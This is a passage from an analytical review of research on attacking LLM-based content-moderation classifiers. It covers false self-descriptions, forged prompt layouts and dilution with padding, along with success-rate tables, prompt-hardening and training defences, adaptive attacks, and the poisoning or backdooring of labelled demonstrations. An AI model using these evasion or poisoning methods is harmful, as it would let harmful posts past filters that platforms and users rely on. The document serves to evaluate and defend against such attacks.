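ASR is also a net figure. If an alteration helps some texts evade the classifier but causes it to catch others it had missed, these effects partly cancel out, and the ASR can be negative. Many other studies count only texts that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack, so their success rates are closer to rASR.

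These are the results for the settings that the researchers selected as best:

| Weakness | Task | Llama ASR | Llama rASR | DeepSeek ASR | DeepSeek rASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-description | Toxicity | 0.692 | 0.783 | 0.080 | 0.095 |
| Self-description | Illicit promotion | 0.789 | 0.825 | 0.602 | 0.804 |
| Self-description | Sentiment | 0.953 | 1.000 | 0.196 | 0.200 |
| Layout confusion | Toxicity | 0.884 | 1.000 | 0.822 | 0.979 |
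| Layout confusion | Illicit promotion | 0.957 | 1.000 | 0.748 | 1.000 |
| Layout confusion | Sentiment | 0.953 | 1.000 | 0.879 | 0.897 |
| Dilution | Toxicity | 0.832 | 0.941 | 0.408 | 0.486 |
| Dilution | Illicit promotion | 0.479 | 0.501 | 0.145 | 0.193 |
| Dilution | Sentiment | 0.953 | 1.000 | 0.979 | 1.000 |

Layout confusion is the most serious attack. It reduced Llama's recall to 0% on all three tasks, and DeepSeek's to 0% on illicit promotion, about 2% on toxicity and 10% on sentiment. These results are for an ordinary prompt. The researchers also tested hardened prompts, some of which held up much better.

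### What a larger model does and doesn't fix

Self-description attacks succeeded much less often on DeepSeek than on Llama in two tasks. The ASR fell from 0.69 to 0.08 on toxicity and from 0.95 to 0.20 on sentiment. He et al. describe the results on the two models as "generally consistent", which overstates the similarity. An operator who moved from the small model to the large one would have removed most of this vulnerability for those two tasks, though not for illicit promotion.

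It isn't clear why illicit promotion is the exception. One possibility is that an insult is recognisable from its words, so a denial has to compete with strong evidence. An advertisement for something illegal may use the same language as one for something legal, which makes it easier for a false claim to change the classification. DeepSeek's low recall on unaltered advertisements fits this explanation, as does Mistral's trouble with surrogacy offers when its prompt had no examples of them.

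Dilution was also much less effective on toxicity and illicit promotion than on sentiment, where its scores were near-perfect against both models. It's doubtful, though, that the models were wrong about sentiment. The study keeps the label of the original negative sentence and counts the answer "positive" as a successful evasion, but a review with one negative sentence among many positive ones is, on most readings, positive. A comment with one threat in it is still threatening, so the sentiment scores are weak evidence of how well dilution could hide a harmful post.

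Layout confusion is therefore the only weakness that clearly carried over to the larger model, which makes sense given how it works. A larger model is better at recognising patterns in its prompt, including those an attacker has supplied. It is also better at labelling the harmless passage correctly, which gives the attacker the label they want.

*Bigger Is Safer* (2026), by contrast, gives a theoretical argument that in-context learning becomes more robust as a model's capacity grows, and supports it with a sentiment experiment on the same film-review data. The experiment makes only small, bounded changes to the model's internal representation of the text. An outsider who adds whole sentences to a post isn't limited in this way, so the result may hold for slight changes of wording but still offer little protection against layout confusion.

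### How well the tests support the claims

The researchers chose the settings for each attack by running a large search against the Llama classifier and keeping the ones that worked best, then reported the results on that same classifier. A real zero-query attacker can't tune attacks this way and would do worse on average than the Llama columns in the table show.

He and colleagues tried eight imitations of a prompt layout, none of which had to match the real one. On toxicity, all eight reduced recall to zero. On illicit promotion, the rASR ranged from 0.18 to 1.00, with an average of 0.71. An attacker who can't test anything can't know which of the eight to pick, so 0.71 is a better guide to that attacker's chances than the 1.00 in the table. The researchers call the attack insensitive to the choice of imitation, which is true for toxicity but not for illicit promotion. Still, an average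 loss of 71% is a bad result for a filter, and a spammer with several accounts could post several versions.

DeepSeek provides a cleaner test of the zero-query claim, because the researchers reused the settings from the search on Llama without retuning them. The large drop for self-description on toxicity may mean that DeepSeek is harder to mislead in this way, or that the version of the attack that suited Llama did not suit DeepSeek, and the study does not show which.

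The number of demonstrations in DeepSeek's prompts is also unclear. The researchers report that it performed best with none, yet they label its clean results as coming from prompts with 32. This matters for layout confusion because a prompt without demonstrations has no real pattern of texts and labels to compete with a false one.

A smaller problem is that the researchers chose harmless texts for layout confusion by leaving out any that the target classifier had wrongly flagged. An attacker who can't query the classifier wouldn't know which texts to leave out. With a false positive rate of 13% on illicit promotion, the exclusion could noticeably affect the results, though hardly enough to change the conclusion.

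The selected settings aren't always the most damaging, either. For self-description, the researchers sometimes chose a version that needed less added text. When they later tested defences, they started from an ASR of 0.955 on illicit promotion, well above the 0.789 in the table, and 0.622 on toxicity, slightly below the table's figure.

No human readers took part, although an advertisement only works if people can understand it. All three alterations make the text longer, which the researchers acknowledge could draw attention from moderators or automated checks. They suggest that readers focus on the beginning of a post and would still get the message. That is plausible for an advertisement, but they leave testing with real users to future work. Some of the alterations wouldn't fit on a platform with a short limit on post length.

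All three tasks have only two labels, so an attacker who causes any error gets the label they want. Many moderation systems use a dozen categories. An attack on one of these might only change a drug advertisement's label from "drugs" to "fraud", and the system would still remove it.

### Tests on newer models

DeepSeek V3.1 is now more than a year old, and newer models might lack some of these weaknesses. *Ranked but Not Stopped* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest test on 2026 models. The researchers asked five systems to sort news articles into four topics: world, sports, business, and science and technology. They then added a note to each article that falsely stated its topic, which exploits the same weakness as self-description. They wrote the note in advance, without trying it on any model.

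A second version of the note added a sentence, also written in advance, that made the false claim more forcefully. The table shows how often the answer changed to the attacker's chosen topic, excluding articles the model had already assigned to it.

| Model | First note | With one more sentence |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-6-luna | 60% | 99% |
| Kimi-K3 | 27% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 21% | 100% |

Qwen3.8-Flash looked fairly resistant to the first note, but after one more sentence it was wrong every time. A low attack success rate for one wording is therefore weak evidence of safety, and this includes DeepSeek's 0.08 on toxicity.

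News sorting differs from moderation. An article about a sports tournament could reasonably be world news, so a false label has less evidence against it than it would with a string of slurs. The prompts also had no demonstrations and did not tell the models to ignore instructions in the articles. The figures show that current models can still be very susceptible to false claims, but they don't measure how often such claims would fool a toxicity filter.

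By contrast, *FlipJev* (Liu, Wang and Xiao, 2026) found that common prompt injections never changed a correct answer from Jev in 10,240 paired tests. Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe, returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers and doesn't write text. It takes the developer's question in one field and the outsider's content in another. The injections included a forged ending to the content followed by a forged answer, which is similar to layout confusion.

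A program then searched for short additions, using the probabilities that Jev returned. The search overturned 58 of 180 correct and confident answers (32%), with up to 2,000 queries per document. A search of this size on an email took about two minutes and cost roughly ten cents.

The researchers next looked for a single addition that would work on many documents. For each of nine datasets, they used ten documents to find one, then tested it on documents not used in the search. These additions overturned 114 of 264 answers, or 43%, whereas a neutral note overturned none. Most of the additions lost nearly all their effect when the researchers changed or reordered the words. They weren't commands, so a model that ignored every instruction in its data might still be vulnerable to them.

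A zero-query attacker could still buy access to a commercial model, search for an addition there and then use it against a platform that runs the same model. The platform would see only the finished post. One addition, found with a question about computer science papers, overturned 90% to 100% of the answers on five other datasets with different questions. This addition was unusually effective, as the average across all 72 combinations was 18%.

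A claim about a text can also come from someone other than its author. In *Whitewashing Hate, Smearing Harmless Content* (2026), a supposed annotator disputed the model's first answer before the model gave a final label. Claude 4.5's accuracy fell from 85.6% to 41.8% on one hate-speech dataset and from 74.8% to 22.5% on another. The model abandoned correct labels for both hateful and harmless texts. Ordinary posters usually can't address the classifier as reviewers, but a platform that lets users appeal to the same model may give them that chance.

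Results on phishing, where a fake web page tries to collect passwords or card details, suggest that the problem extends beyond toy tasks. *Clouding the Mirror* (2026) includes cases in which text on a page led GPT-5 to classify it as legitimate. In another case, GPT-5 described the signs of phishing in its explanation but gave an answer that was neither yes nor no. Software that treats any unexpected answer as "not phishing" would have let that page through.

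### When the wrong answer looks confident

A platform might send uncertain answers to human reviewers, hoping to catch those where the classifier was misled. Yao and colleagues tested this with a low-confidence alarm, setting the threshold so that no more than about 5% of ordinary articles would trigger it.

On the three models in the table above, the alarm missed 51% to 70% of the answers that the first note had changed. These are rough estimates from fairly small numbers of articles. With the extra sentence, it missed 99% to 100%.

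The misled answers did tend to be less confident than the ordinary ones. When a random misled answer was compared with a random ordinary answer from the affected articles, the misled one was less confident in 80% to 91% of cases for the first note and 70% to 79% for the second. But although most ordinary answers had a probability close to 1.00, a few were much less certain, and the alarm threshold has to be about 0.62 to 0.70 to leave most of those few unflagged. A misled answer with a probability of 0.80 therefore doesn't set off the alarm, even though it is less confident than nearly every ordinary answer.

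Such an alarm may work less well in moderation than in news. The researchers also tried sorting Yahoo Answers questions into easily confused categories, where the models were right only 71% to 78% of the time. Low confidence was a much poorer sign of tampering there. It was no better than chance for two of the five systems, and for three of the five it could not reliably separate misled answers from ordinary ones.

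### Would a fine-tuned classifier be safer?

A traditional fine-tuned classifier receives only the test text, with no instruction for the text to contradict or labelled examples for it to imitate. Layout confusion, the strongest of the three attacks on DeepSeek, would therefore probably lose most of its effect. The other two might still work, because a model trained on whole comments could still give too much weight to friendly words or be misled by harmless padding.

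He and colleagues could have tested this easily, because they had fine-tuned a version of BERT for each of their three tasks. These models were about as accurate as the Llama classifier, with 92.3% on toxicity (Llama 90.4%), 94.8% on illicit promotion (Llama 90.9%), and 90.9% on sentiment (Llama 94.6%). But the researchers used them only as practice targets for older attacks and report no results for the new attacks on them.

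Those older attacks make small changes, such as swapping a word for a synonym, adding a typo or replacing a letter with one that looks the same. A program tried changes on the fine-tuned BERT model and kept the ones that misled it. The researchers then gave these texts to the Llama classifier. The highest ASR was about 0.08 on toxicity, 0.10 on illicit promotion and 0.12 on sentiment.

They take this as evidence that ICL classifiers have different weaknesses from traditional ones. The result shows that the words that cause errors in BERT mostly don't cause errors in Llama. Small changes might still fool ICL classifiers, since nobody ran the search against Llama itself. The comparison also favors the new attacks, because their settings came from a search on the model they were attacking, while the older attacks were transferred from another model.

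Research gives little reason to think trained classifiers are safe. In *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025) report that altered texts can reduce the accuracy of leading toxicity classifiers to near zero. They studied fine-tuned versions of BERT and the related model RoBERTa, then extended the work to Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier with eight billion weights. In one RoBERTa model, a single component of the attention mechanism caused much of the damage, and switching it off restored 70 percentage points of accuracy on altered texts. They also found that vulnerability varied across texts about different minority groups, so an attack could leave some groups with much less protection than an overall figure suggests.

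*Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (2024) describes TREPAT, an attack that uses a language model to rephrase texts. It misled BERT classifiers on four misinformation tasks and clearly outperformed an established word-replacement attack on longer texts. Longer texts offer more places to make a change. A language model's rewording can also be more fluent than the synonym substitutions of older attacks.

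Fine-tuning can make a model less robust to attacks. *Adversarial Robustness of Open-source Text Classification Models and Fine-Tuning Chains* (2024) compared ten pairs of models before and after fine-tuning, using six attacks and four datasets. Fine-tuning made all eight models with the BERT design less robust, by about 17% on average, but made the two with the ELECTRA design more robust. Robustness therefore depends on the choice of model as well as the choice between prompting and fine-tuning.

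These results mostly involve attackers who can test drafts or see scores, so comparing them with the zero-query figures would make fine-tuned classifiers look worse than they are. The news experiment by Yao and colleagues comes closest to a direct comparison. One of their five systems was an encoder trained to judge whether one statement follows from another. It was not trained to follow instructions, but it can sort articles by testing whether "this text is about sports" follows from each one.

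The researchers added the first note to 110 articles, placing it where their search had found that added text worked best against each system. It changed the encoder's answer in 57% of cases, compared with 63% for gpt-6-luna, 30% for Kimi-K3 and 23% for Qwen3.8-Flash. So a model doesn't have to follow instructions to be misled by a false label, and the label's words may be enough. When the researchers searched for the most effective text for each system, the encoder's answer changed in 89% of cases and the three language models' answers changed in all of them. However, the encoder had no training on the four topics, and a classifier fine-tuned on thousands of labelled articles might have relied more on the article and less on the note.

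Liu and colleagues point out another advantage of a fine-tuned classifier. It does a single job, so a trick that works on it is useful only for that job. A general model serves many customers, so an attacker can find its weak points in one application and exploit them in another. If a platform trains its own classifier and keeps it private, attackers have no similar model to practise on unless they can buy or download a close copy.

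Against an ordinary spammer who posts only once, a fine-tuned classifier is probably safer than one that uses in-context learning, mainly because it has no prompt layout to imitate. This conclusion is based on how the two kinds of classifier work, and nobody seems to have tested them on the same texts. Neither kind has done well against attackers who can try many drafts and see the scores.

Using both BERT and Llama may be better than choosing one, because the changes that misled BERT rarely misled Llama. This suggests that a text built to fool one kind of classifier will often fail against the other. Two prompted models would not give the same protection. Yao and colleagues took the articles on which their stronger note had misled one of the three language models and gave them to another, which chose the same wrong topic in 99% to 100% of cases.

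## Hardening the prompt and what it costs

An operator can rewrite its prompt in a few minutes to try to defend against manipulated posts. He et al. tested three such defences: adding examples of manipulated texts with their true labels, adding a warning, and replacing the template's markers with random strings. They tested these on the Llama classifier with 32 demonstrations, using the strongest version of each attack, and report no defence results for DeepSeek.

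They measured by how many percentage points each defence lowered the attack success rate (ASR) and the accuracy on unaltered texts. They treated a loss of more than 5 points of accuracy as unacceptable.

### Manipulated examples with their true labels

Developers have long used adversarial training, which means retraining a model on data that includes altered texts. He and colleagues put the altered texts in the prompt instead, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. The operator alters harmful texts from its demonstration pool as an attacker would, keeps their true labels and replaces some of the ordinary demonstrations with them. The news site's prompt might then include an insulting comment that contains a claim to be friendly, followed by the label "toxic".

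An example like this targets self-description, because it shows the model that a text's claim about itself doesn't determine its label. An insult buried in pleasant sentences and labelled "toxic" targets dilution by showing that one bad sentence is enough to make a text toxic. In the tests, manipulated examples made up 10% or 15% of the demonstrations (three or four out of 32). The table gives the ASR with and without them.

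| Task | Self-description | Layout confusion | Dilution | Accuracy on unaltered texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 62.2% → 4.6% | 88.4% → 88.4% | 83.2% → 26.2% | 90.4% → 88.0% |
| Illicit promotion | 95.5% → 51.7% | 95.7% → 95.7% | 47.9% → 0.6% | 90.9% → 89.7% |
| Sentiment | 95.3% → 5.8% | 95.3% → 95.3% | 95.3% → −2.6% | 94.6% → 92.5% |

The negative figure means that the classifier caught slightly more of the altered reviews than of the originals.

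On the toxicity task, adding a few examples of harmful texts reduced self-description from a serious problem to a minor one but lowered accuracy by 2.4 points. The examples had no effect on layout confusion on any task, because they don't show the model where the test text begins and ends.

Hardening the prompt may also make the classifier flag harmless comments whose writers say they mean no offence. Every manipulated example starts as a harmful text, so the model could learn to treat a self-description as a sign of toxicity. The tests would miss this because the ASR covers only harmful texts and the accuracy figure covers only unaltered ones. He and colleagues note that assertive statements of this kind are common in benign messages. An operator could check for the problem by adding the same claims and padding to harmless texts and counting the false alarms.

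### Warnings and random markers

The warning covers all three weaknesses by telling the model that the last message may contain false claims, extra question-and-answer pairs or hidden harmful statements. It works only if the model acts on it. The researchers tried short, medium and long versions, placing each before the demonstrations, after them, or in both positions.

The largest reduction was against dilution on toxicity, where the medium warning in both places lowered the ASR by 39.4 points. The long warning in the same places lowered it by only 2.2. Against self-description, no warning lowered the ASR by more than 8.8 points on any task, and none of the nine combinations changed it on sentiment. Every reported reduction against layout confusion was zero.

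Most warnings lowered accuracy by less than a point. Illicit promotion was again the exception. Five of its nine combinations lowered accuracy by more than 5 points, and the worst lowered it by 14.5.

A warning may work better on other models than it did in these tests. The study lists its Qwen and Mistral models as "Instruct" versions, which are trained to follow instructions, but lists Llama 3.1 8B without that label. If the researchers used the base version of Llama, it had no such training and would have treated the warning largely as more text to continue. In the editing tests by Panthi and colleagues, current models responded well to markers combined with an explicit instruction, so operators using newer models have reason to test a warning before dismissing it.

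Random markers are meant to prevent only layout confusion. The software replaces words such as "Comment:" and "Label:" with random strings of letters and digits, and the instruction defines each string. Some versions also enclose the test text in a pair of random tags. An outsider can't guess the strings, so a forged layout won't match the real one.

No software checks the random markers as it would a password. The model receives them as more tokens and still has to infer the structure from the pattern. In the original attack, the imitations didn't have to match the real template, and changing the template made no difference. Random markers alone did not reduce layout confusion in any of the six settings on any of the three tasks. The study's results contradict the claim in its introduction that the markers achieved a reduction of up to 99.1% on illicit promotion.

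Without the tags, random markers lowered accuracy by up to 4.3 points on toxicity and by less on the other tasks. Adding the tags lowered accuracy on illicit promotion by 13.6 to 20 points.

### All three defences together

He and colleagues posted their study in January 2026 as an extended version of a paper accepted by the ACM Web Conference. They claim in the abstract that a joint defence mitigates all the attacks with less than 5% accuracy loss, but the study's detailed results don't support this.

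For the settings that combine all three defences, the table below shows the share of altered harmful texts that the classifier caught, calculated from the reported reductions.

| Task and setting | Accuracy lost | Self-description | Layout confusion | Dilution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, first | 11.6 points | 83% | 94% | 100% |
| Toxicity, second | 4.2 points | 80% | 0% | 100% |
| Illicit promotion, first | 11.0 points | 82% | 100% | 100% |
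| Illicit promotion, second | 7.1 points | 30% | 32% | 100% |
| Sentiment | 2.5 points | nearly 100% | 53% | 100% |

On toxicity, the setting that stops layout confusion causes more than twice the loss the researchers allow, and the setting within their limit doesn't stop layout confusion at all. Both illicit-promotion settings exceed the limit. Only the sentiment setting stays within the limit and has some effect on every attack, but nearly half of the reviews altered for layout confusion still get through.

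Still, the first toxicity setting did something that none of its parts could do alone. Perhaps the manipulated examples show the model forged layouts inside harmful texts, while the random markers make the real layout look different from the forged ones, so that each defence supplies information the other lacks. The evidence is mixed. Without a warning, the two together caught 61.5% of the illicit advertisements altered for layout confusion, but lowered accuracy by 19.9 points, and they caught none of the toxic comments.

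The two toxicity settings differ only in the share of manipulated examples and the position of the warning, yet one catches 94% of the comments altered for layout confusion and the other catches none. A defence this sensitive could stop working after a routine edit to the prompt. The researchers also picked these settings from a larger search and do not describe using a separate set of texts to choose them, so the settings might do worse on new posts.

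He and colleagues recommend a joint defence as standard practice and supply a tool that applies their best settings by default. The tool is a reasonable starting point for an operator that can accept the accuracy loss, but the operator would still have to measure both the protection and the loss on its own model and posts.

### What the lost accuracy means in practice

Suppose a classifier judges 1,000 comments, half of them toxic. At the original accuracy of 90.4%, it makes 96 mistakes. The setting that stops layout confusion lowers accuracy to 78.8%, which means 212 mistakes. The other setting, which stays within the limit, loses less accuracy but still raises the number of mistakes to 138.

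The study doesn't break down the extra 116 mistakes by type. The original 96 were 58 missed toxic comments and 38 false alarms. Recall would drop from 88% to 65% if the extra mistakes were all missed toxic comments, and the false positive rate would rise from 7.6% to about 31% if they were all false alarms.

False alarms seem more likely. The hardened classifier caught every toxic comment that the researchers had padded with harmless text, while the original classifier caught only 88% of toxic comments without padding. Padding shouldn't make insults easier to spot, so the hardened classifier may be reacting to the padding itself or flagging all comments more readily.

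On a site where one comment in a hundred is toxic, a 31% false positive rate would mean about 305 false alarms per 1,000 comments, up from 75. The filter would catch about nine of the ten toxic comments.

To choose between settings, He and colleagues combine protection and cost in one score:

$$\text{DE} = \text{ASRR} - \lambda \cdot \text{AD}$$

ASRR is the reduction in attack success rate and AD is the accuracy lost, both in percentage points. With $\lambda$ set to 1, a point of each counts equally. But the accuracy loss applies to every post, while the reduction matters only for posts that someone has altered.

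On the 1,000 balanced comments, the hardened prompt breaks even with the original when about 124 of the 500 toxic comments, or roughly a quarter, are altered for layout confusion. This rough estimate assumes that the hardened prompt's 116 extra mistakes are all false alarms, so both prompts catch 88.4% of unaltered toxic comments. The original prompt misses every altered comment, while the hardened prompt catches 93.6% of them. The hardened prompt therefore makes 0.936 fewer mistakes per altered comment on average, and dividing 116 by 0.936 gives the break-even number.

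Few sites are likely to face attacks on that scale. But a missed threat can do far more harm than a false alarm, and an operator who weighs the two differently would get a different answer. If few posts carry the attack, it may be better to keep the ordinary prompt and run a hardened one as a second check on posts that look unusual.

### Attackers who know the defence

In the tests of manipulated examples, the researchers took the demonstrations from the training texts and the attacks from the test texts, so the model never saw the same text twice. But they produced both with the same attack methods. The results show that the model can recognise an alteration after seeing others like it, but the tests didn't cover a spammer who reads about the defence and switches to a different method.

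The difference is easier to see in symbols. Let $d$ be a defence, $a_0$ an attack chosen before the defence existed, and $A$ the set of all attacks that someone could make. A fixed test measures the success of $a_0$ against $d$, while the operator needs to know the success of the best attack available:

$$\text{ASR}(a_0, d) \le \max_{a \in A} \text{ASR}(a, d)$$

The fixed test gives only a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve. A low result may therefore mean only that $a_0$ is out of date, though a high result still counts against the defence. Qwen3.8-Flash's resistance to the first note in the news-sorting tests was misleading in the same way.

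An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) trains an attacker against each defended model and calls this the more realistic test. Google trained its Gemini models to resist known attacks, and *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) explains that a hand-written set of attacks covers so little that a model may fail on unseen ones even in the same scenario. A prompt with three or four manipulated demonstrations covers far less than such a set.

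Recent studies of prompt injection mostly find that defences that look strong against fixed attacks are much weaker against adaptive ones. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested two prompt-based defences, one that marks off trusted text and one that repeats the operator's request after the outsider's text. Fixed attacks had success rates as low as 1% against these defences, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. Even the most robust model in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) resisted only 66% of attacks at the largest query budget.

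These studies mostly concern assistants and agents, and their attackers can try many times. An ordinary spammer with no access to the classifier would do worse, but could sometimes adapt without querying it. He and colleagues have published their defences and code, so a spammer could build a similar hardened prompt on a downloaded copy of Llama and practise attacking it.

Filtering a model's answers with ordinary software did withstand an adaptive attacker. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defence configurations with more than 20,000 attacks that tried to extract secrets from a model. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The software filter, which checked each answer before the user saw it, let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks.

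This solution doesn't work for a classifier. Software can search an answer for a known secret, but it can't tell a wrong "acceptable" from a right one without judging the post itself, which is the classifier's job.

### Training a model to keep data apart

A prompt can only ask a model to treat a passage as data. Developers can also train the model to do so.

*StruQ* (2024) combines training with a front end, which is ordinary software between the application and the model. The front end uses reserved markers to put the operator's instruction and the outsider's text in separate sections, and deletes any reserved markers the outsider has typed. Training teaches the model to follow only the instruction in the operator's section. Unlike random markers in a prompt, these markers have a meaning the model learned in training, and an outsider can't reproduce them exactly.

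*SecAlign* (2024) uses the same kind of markers and filter but a different training method. In one example, the instruction is to write a Python function, and the data describes a function that checks whether a number is prime, followed by a planted question about whether dinosaurs exist. Training makes the model more likely to follow the instruction and less likely to answer the planted question. Software can build these cases by joining strings, without hand labeling. About 90% of the planted requests are only added to the data, and the other 10% also imitate the layout of a prompt, which is the closest this training comes to layout confusion.

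*May I have your Attention?* (2025) reports that both methods reduce the success rate of hand-written attacks to nearly zero, and that SecAlign does the same for strong attacks found by automated search. It also presents attacks designed around the model's architecture that break defences of this type. Such attacks take much more skill than copying a false claim into an advertisement, so the training could still be worthwhile against ordinary spammers.

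A third method ranks the sources of instructions. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) compares current models to a computer on which every program runs with full privileges. It proposes ranking sources in three levels and training models to follow the higher-ranked source when two instructions conflict, so an operator's instruction would override one in a user's post. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses five levels and penalises violations more heavily when they override the most trusted sources.

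It's uncertain how much these methods would help a text classifier. They teach a model to ignore commands in data, but a post can describe itself as harmless without giving a command, and a padded post may contain neither a command nor a claim. The model then has no conflicting instructions to rank. The methods are better suited to layout confusion, which depends on the model misreading where the outsider's text ends, but He et al. didn't test models trained in these ways, so even that is a guess.

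In-context learning also creates a problem for the front end, because neither section of the prompt suits the demonstrations. The model may learn to ignore the examples that define the task if they go in the data section, but putting them in the operator's section means the model will treat texts that strangers may have written as trusted.

An operator who rents a model can't retrain it and has to take what the supplier offers. StruQ reports that retraining caused little loss of general usefulness, but Zverev and colleagues found that their fine-tuned models became markedly worse at following legitimate requests. An operator would want to measure the effect on its own task before switching.

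### Cleaning the text and judging it in parts

Software can also change a post before the classifier receives it. The most useful change is to make the classifier's input match what readers will see. If an attacker has used formatting to hide harmless padding, the software has to delete the padding as well as the formatting codes, because the padding would work just as well on the classifier without them. The attacker would then have to show the padding to readers, which makes an advertisement less effective.

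Removing suspicious phrases is less promising. If the software deleted everything that looked like a prompt marker, an attacker could use a different one, and He and colleagues deliberately included imitation markers that simple filters would miss. Removing every claim of harmlessness would damage many honest posts. David C, writing for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), advises caution about any list of forbidden phrases because an attacker can reword a message endlessly.

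A trained detector can look for more than fixed phrases. *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (2026) describes one that checks each sentence of a document, using the user's request and the surrounding text as context. Software could remove a bad sentence and keep the rest. But the detector looks for malicious instructions, so it could miss a false claim or friendly padding. Removing the suspicious sentence and judging the rest may also be wrong for content moderation, because an attempt to mislead the filter is a reason to look more closely at the whole post.

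The operator can counter dilution more directly by splitting a long post into parts, classifying each part separately and flagging the post if any part is harmful. Ordinary software then applies the "worst sentence" rule, which the model can't be relied on to apply. This might also weaken the other two attacks, because a false claim or forged layout in one part can't affect the verdict on another. An attacker could respond by putting the claim and the harmful message in the same sentence.

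False alarms are the main cost, because each part gives the classifier another chance to make one. If the false positive rate for a single part is $f$ and the errors are independent, the rate for a harmless post with $n$ parts is

$$1 - (1 - f)^n$$

Llama's false positive rate on toxicity was 7.6%. At that rate per part, a harmless post with ten parts would have a 55% chance of being flagged if the errors were independent. To keep the rate for the whole post at 7.6%, the operator would have to cut the rate per part to about 0.8%, probably by raising the threshold for flagging, and would then miss more harmful sentences. The errors in one post are unlikely to be fully independent, so the real increase may be smaller.

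Splitting also removes context. "He called me a worthless idiot" reads differently when the next sentence asks for help with a bully, and two innocent-looking sentences can together form a threat. Overlapping parts would keep some context but increase the number of verdicts. The method doesn't suit sentiment classification, where the label should reflect the whole review.

Ten parts also require ten prompts, each with its own copy of the demonstrations. Putting several parts in one prompt would be cheaper, but they would be next to each other again, and one could imitate the prompt's layout and affect the rest. An operator who saves money by classifying several users' comments in one prompt takes the same risk, because one user's comment could change the verdict on another's.

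### No complete fix

David C advises operators to treat prompt injection as a residual risk, one that remains after they have applied their defences. Marking off the data and training a model to favour instructions over data can make attacks harder, but in his view no product can remove the risk entirely. He recommends being wary of suppliers who claim to "stop" prompt injection and preferring those who can explain how they reduce it. He adds that a language model may be unsuitable for a system where the remaining risk is unacceptable.

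In his post, he mainly argues that likening prompt injection to SQL injection is dangerous, because models have no inherent boundary between data and instructions and prompt injection may never be fixed as completely. But he warns that if developers build AI applications without prompt injection in mind, a wave of breaches may follow like the one SQL injection caused. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, after many websites had come to depend on databases without adequate protection, and it took a decade of breaches to produce safer defaults.

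He puts more weight on limits set by ordinary software than on keeping malicious text away from the model. He passes on a rule from a discussion between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model reading someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. This works well for an email assistant, whose tools can be turned off while it reads a stranger's message.

A moderation filter is harder to restrict in this way, because its purpose is to decide whether a stranger's text may appear. Under a strict reading of the rule, an "acceptable" verdict on a post deserves no more trust than the author's claim that the post is acceptable. A "toxic" verdict is more credible, since few authors try to have their own posts removed. An operator could therefore let the classifier add restrictions but never lift them, so that an "acceptable" verdict couldn't override a block from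 another filter or release a post that users had reported.

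## Tampering with the labelled examples

The defences described so far protect the classifier from the text it classifies, and most of them rely on its labelled examples being sound. If someone has tampered with those examples, the classifier can mislabel posts whose authors did nothing unusual.

In the prompt $[t; D; x]$, a new post changes only $x$, while a change to $D$ can affect every post that the software judges with those demonstrations. The attacker doesn't have to retrain anything, because the classifier's rule is in the prompt. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) warns that traditional defences may struggle because the attack leaves the model's weights unchanged.

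In-context learning also makes recovery from tampering easier. Once the operator deletes a planted example, it no longer affects the classifier from the next prompt onward. A fine-tuned classifier would keep what it had learned from the example until someone retrained it.

An attacker who has access to the demonstrations and wants to make a filter useless can try to lower its accuracy on everything. A seller who only wants to get advertisements through would prefer a backdoor, a planted association that changes the label when a chosen phrase or other feature (the trigger) is present. Without the trigger, the filter works normally. An attacker who can also edit the instruction can rewrite the rule itself.

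With random selection, the reach of planted examples is easy to estimate. If a share $p$ of the pool is planted and the software draws $k$ demonstrations at random for each post, the share of prompts with at least one planted example is about

$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

If 50 examples in a pool of 5,000 are planted and each prompt uses 32 randomly drawn demonstrations, the chance that a prompt contains at least one planted example is about 28%. If the software draws one random set and reuses it, there is about a 28% chance that every prompt contains a planted example; otherwise, none does.

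### Lowering accuracy across the board

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Demonstration Attacks on Large Language Models*, altered the labelled examples but not the test text. Their attacker could see the model's score for each label, and made small changes to the examples' spelling and wording, but not their labels, until the model misclassified a particular test text. They tested GPT2-XL, LLaMA-7B and Vicuna-7B on four datasets, covering film-review sentiment, the topics of encyclopaedia entries, types of question, and whether one statement follows from another.

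With eight demonstrations, LLaMA-7B's accuracy fell from 92.2% to 40.2% on sentiment classification and from 77.8% to 1.8% on encyclopaedia topics. Human annotators judged about nine in ten of the successful alterations coherent, grammatical and fluent, so a moderator skimming the pool of examples would probably not notice them.

These figures are for an attacker who knows the test text in advance and tailors the demonstrations to it. Someone tampering with a shared pool usually doesn't know what other people will post, so the researchers also looked for altered demonstrations that would work on many texts. They reached a success rate of 72.3% on unseen encyclopaedia entries.

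Wang and colleagues conclude that using more demonstrations makes ICL less robust. On encyclopaedia topics, the attack's success rate against LLaMA-7B rose from 59% with one demonstration to 98% with eight. But their attacker could alter every demonstration, so adding demonstrations also gave the attacker more text to change. An outsider who has planted two demonstrations gains nothing when the operator adds thirty sound ones, which probably weaken the attack.

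*Evaluating and Safeguarding the Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based In-Context Learning* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2024) later tested the same attack on LLaMA-2-7B, again with eight randomly chosen demonstrations, and found much smaller effects. The attack succeeded in 34% of cases on sentiment, 19% on question types and 14% on whether one statement follows from another, compared with 56%, 91% and 100% in the original test on LLaMA-7B. The newer model may explain part of the gap, and so may differences in the prompts or the search. Yu and colleagues also found that demonstrations altered this way for one model did not work on others.

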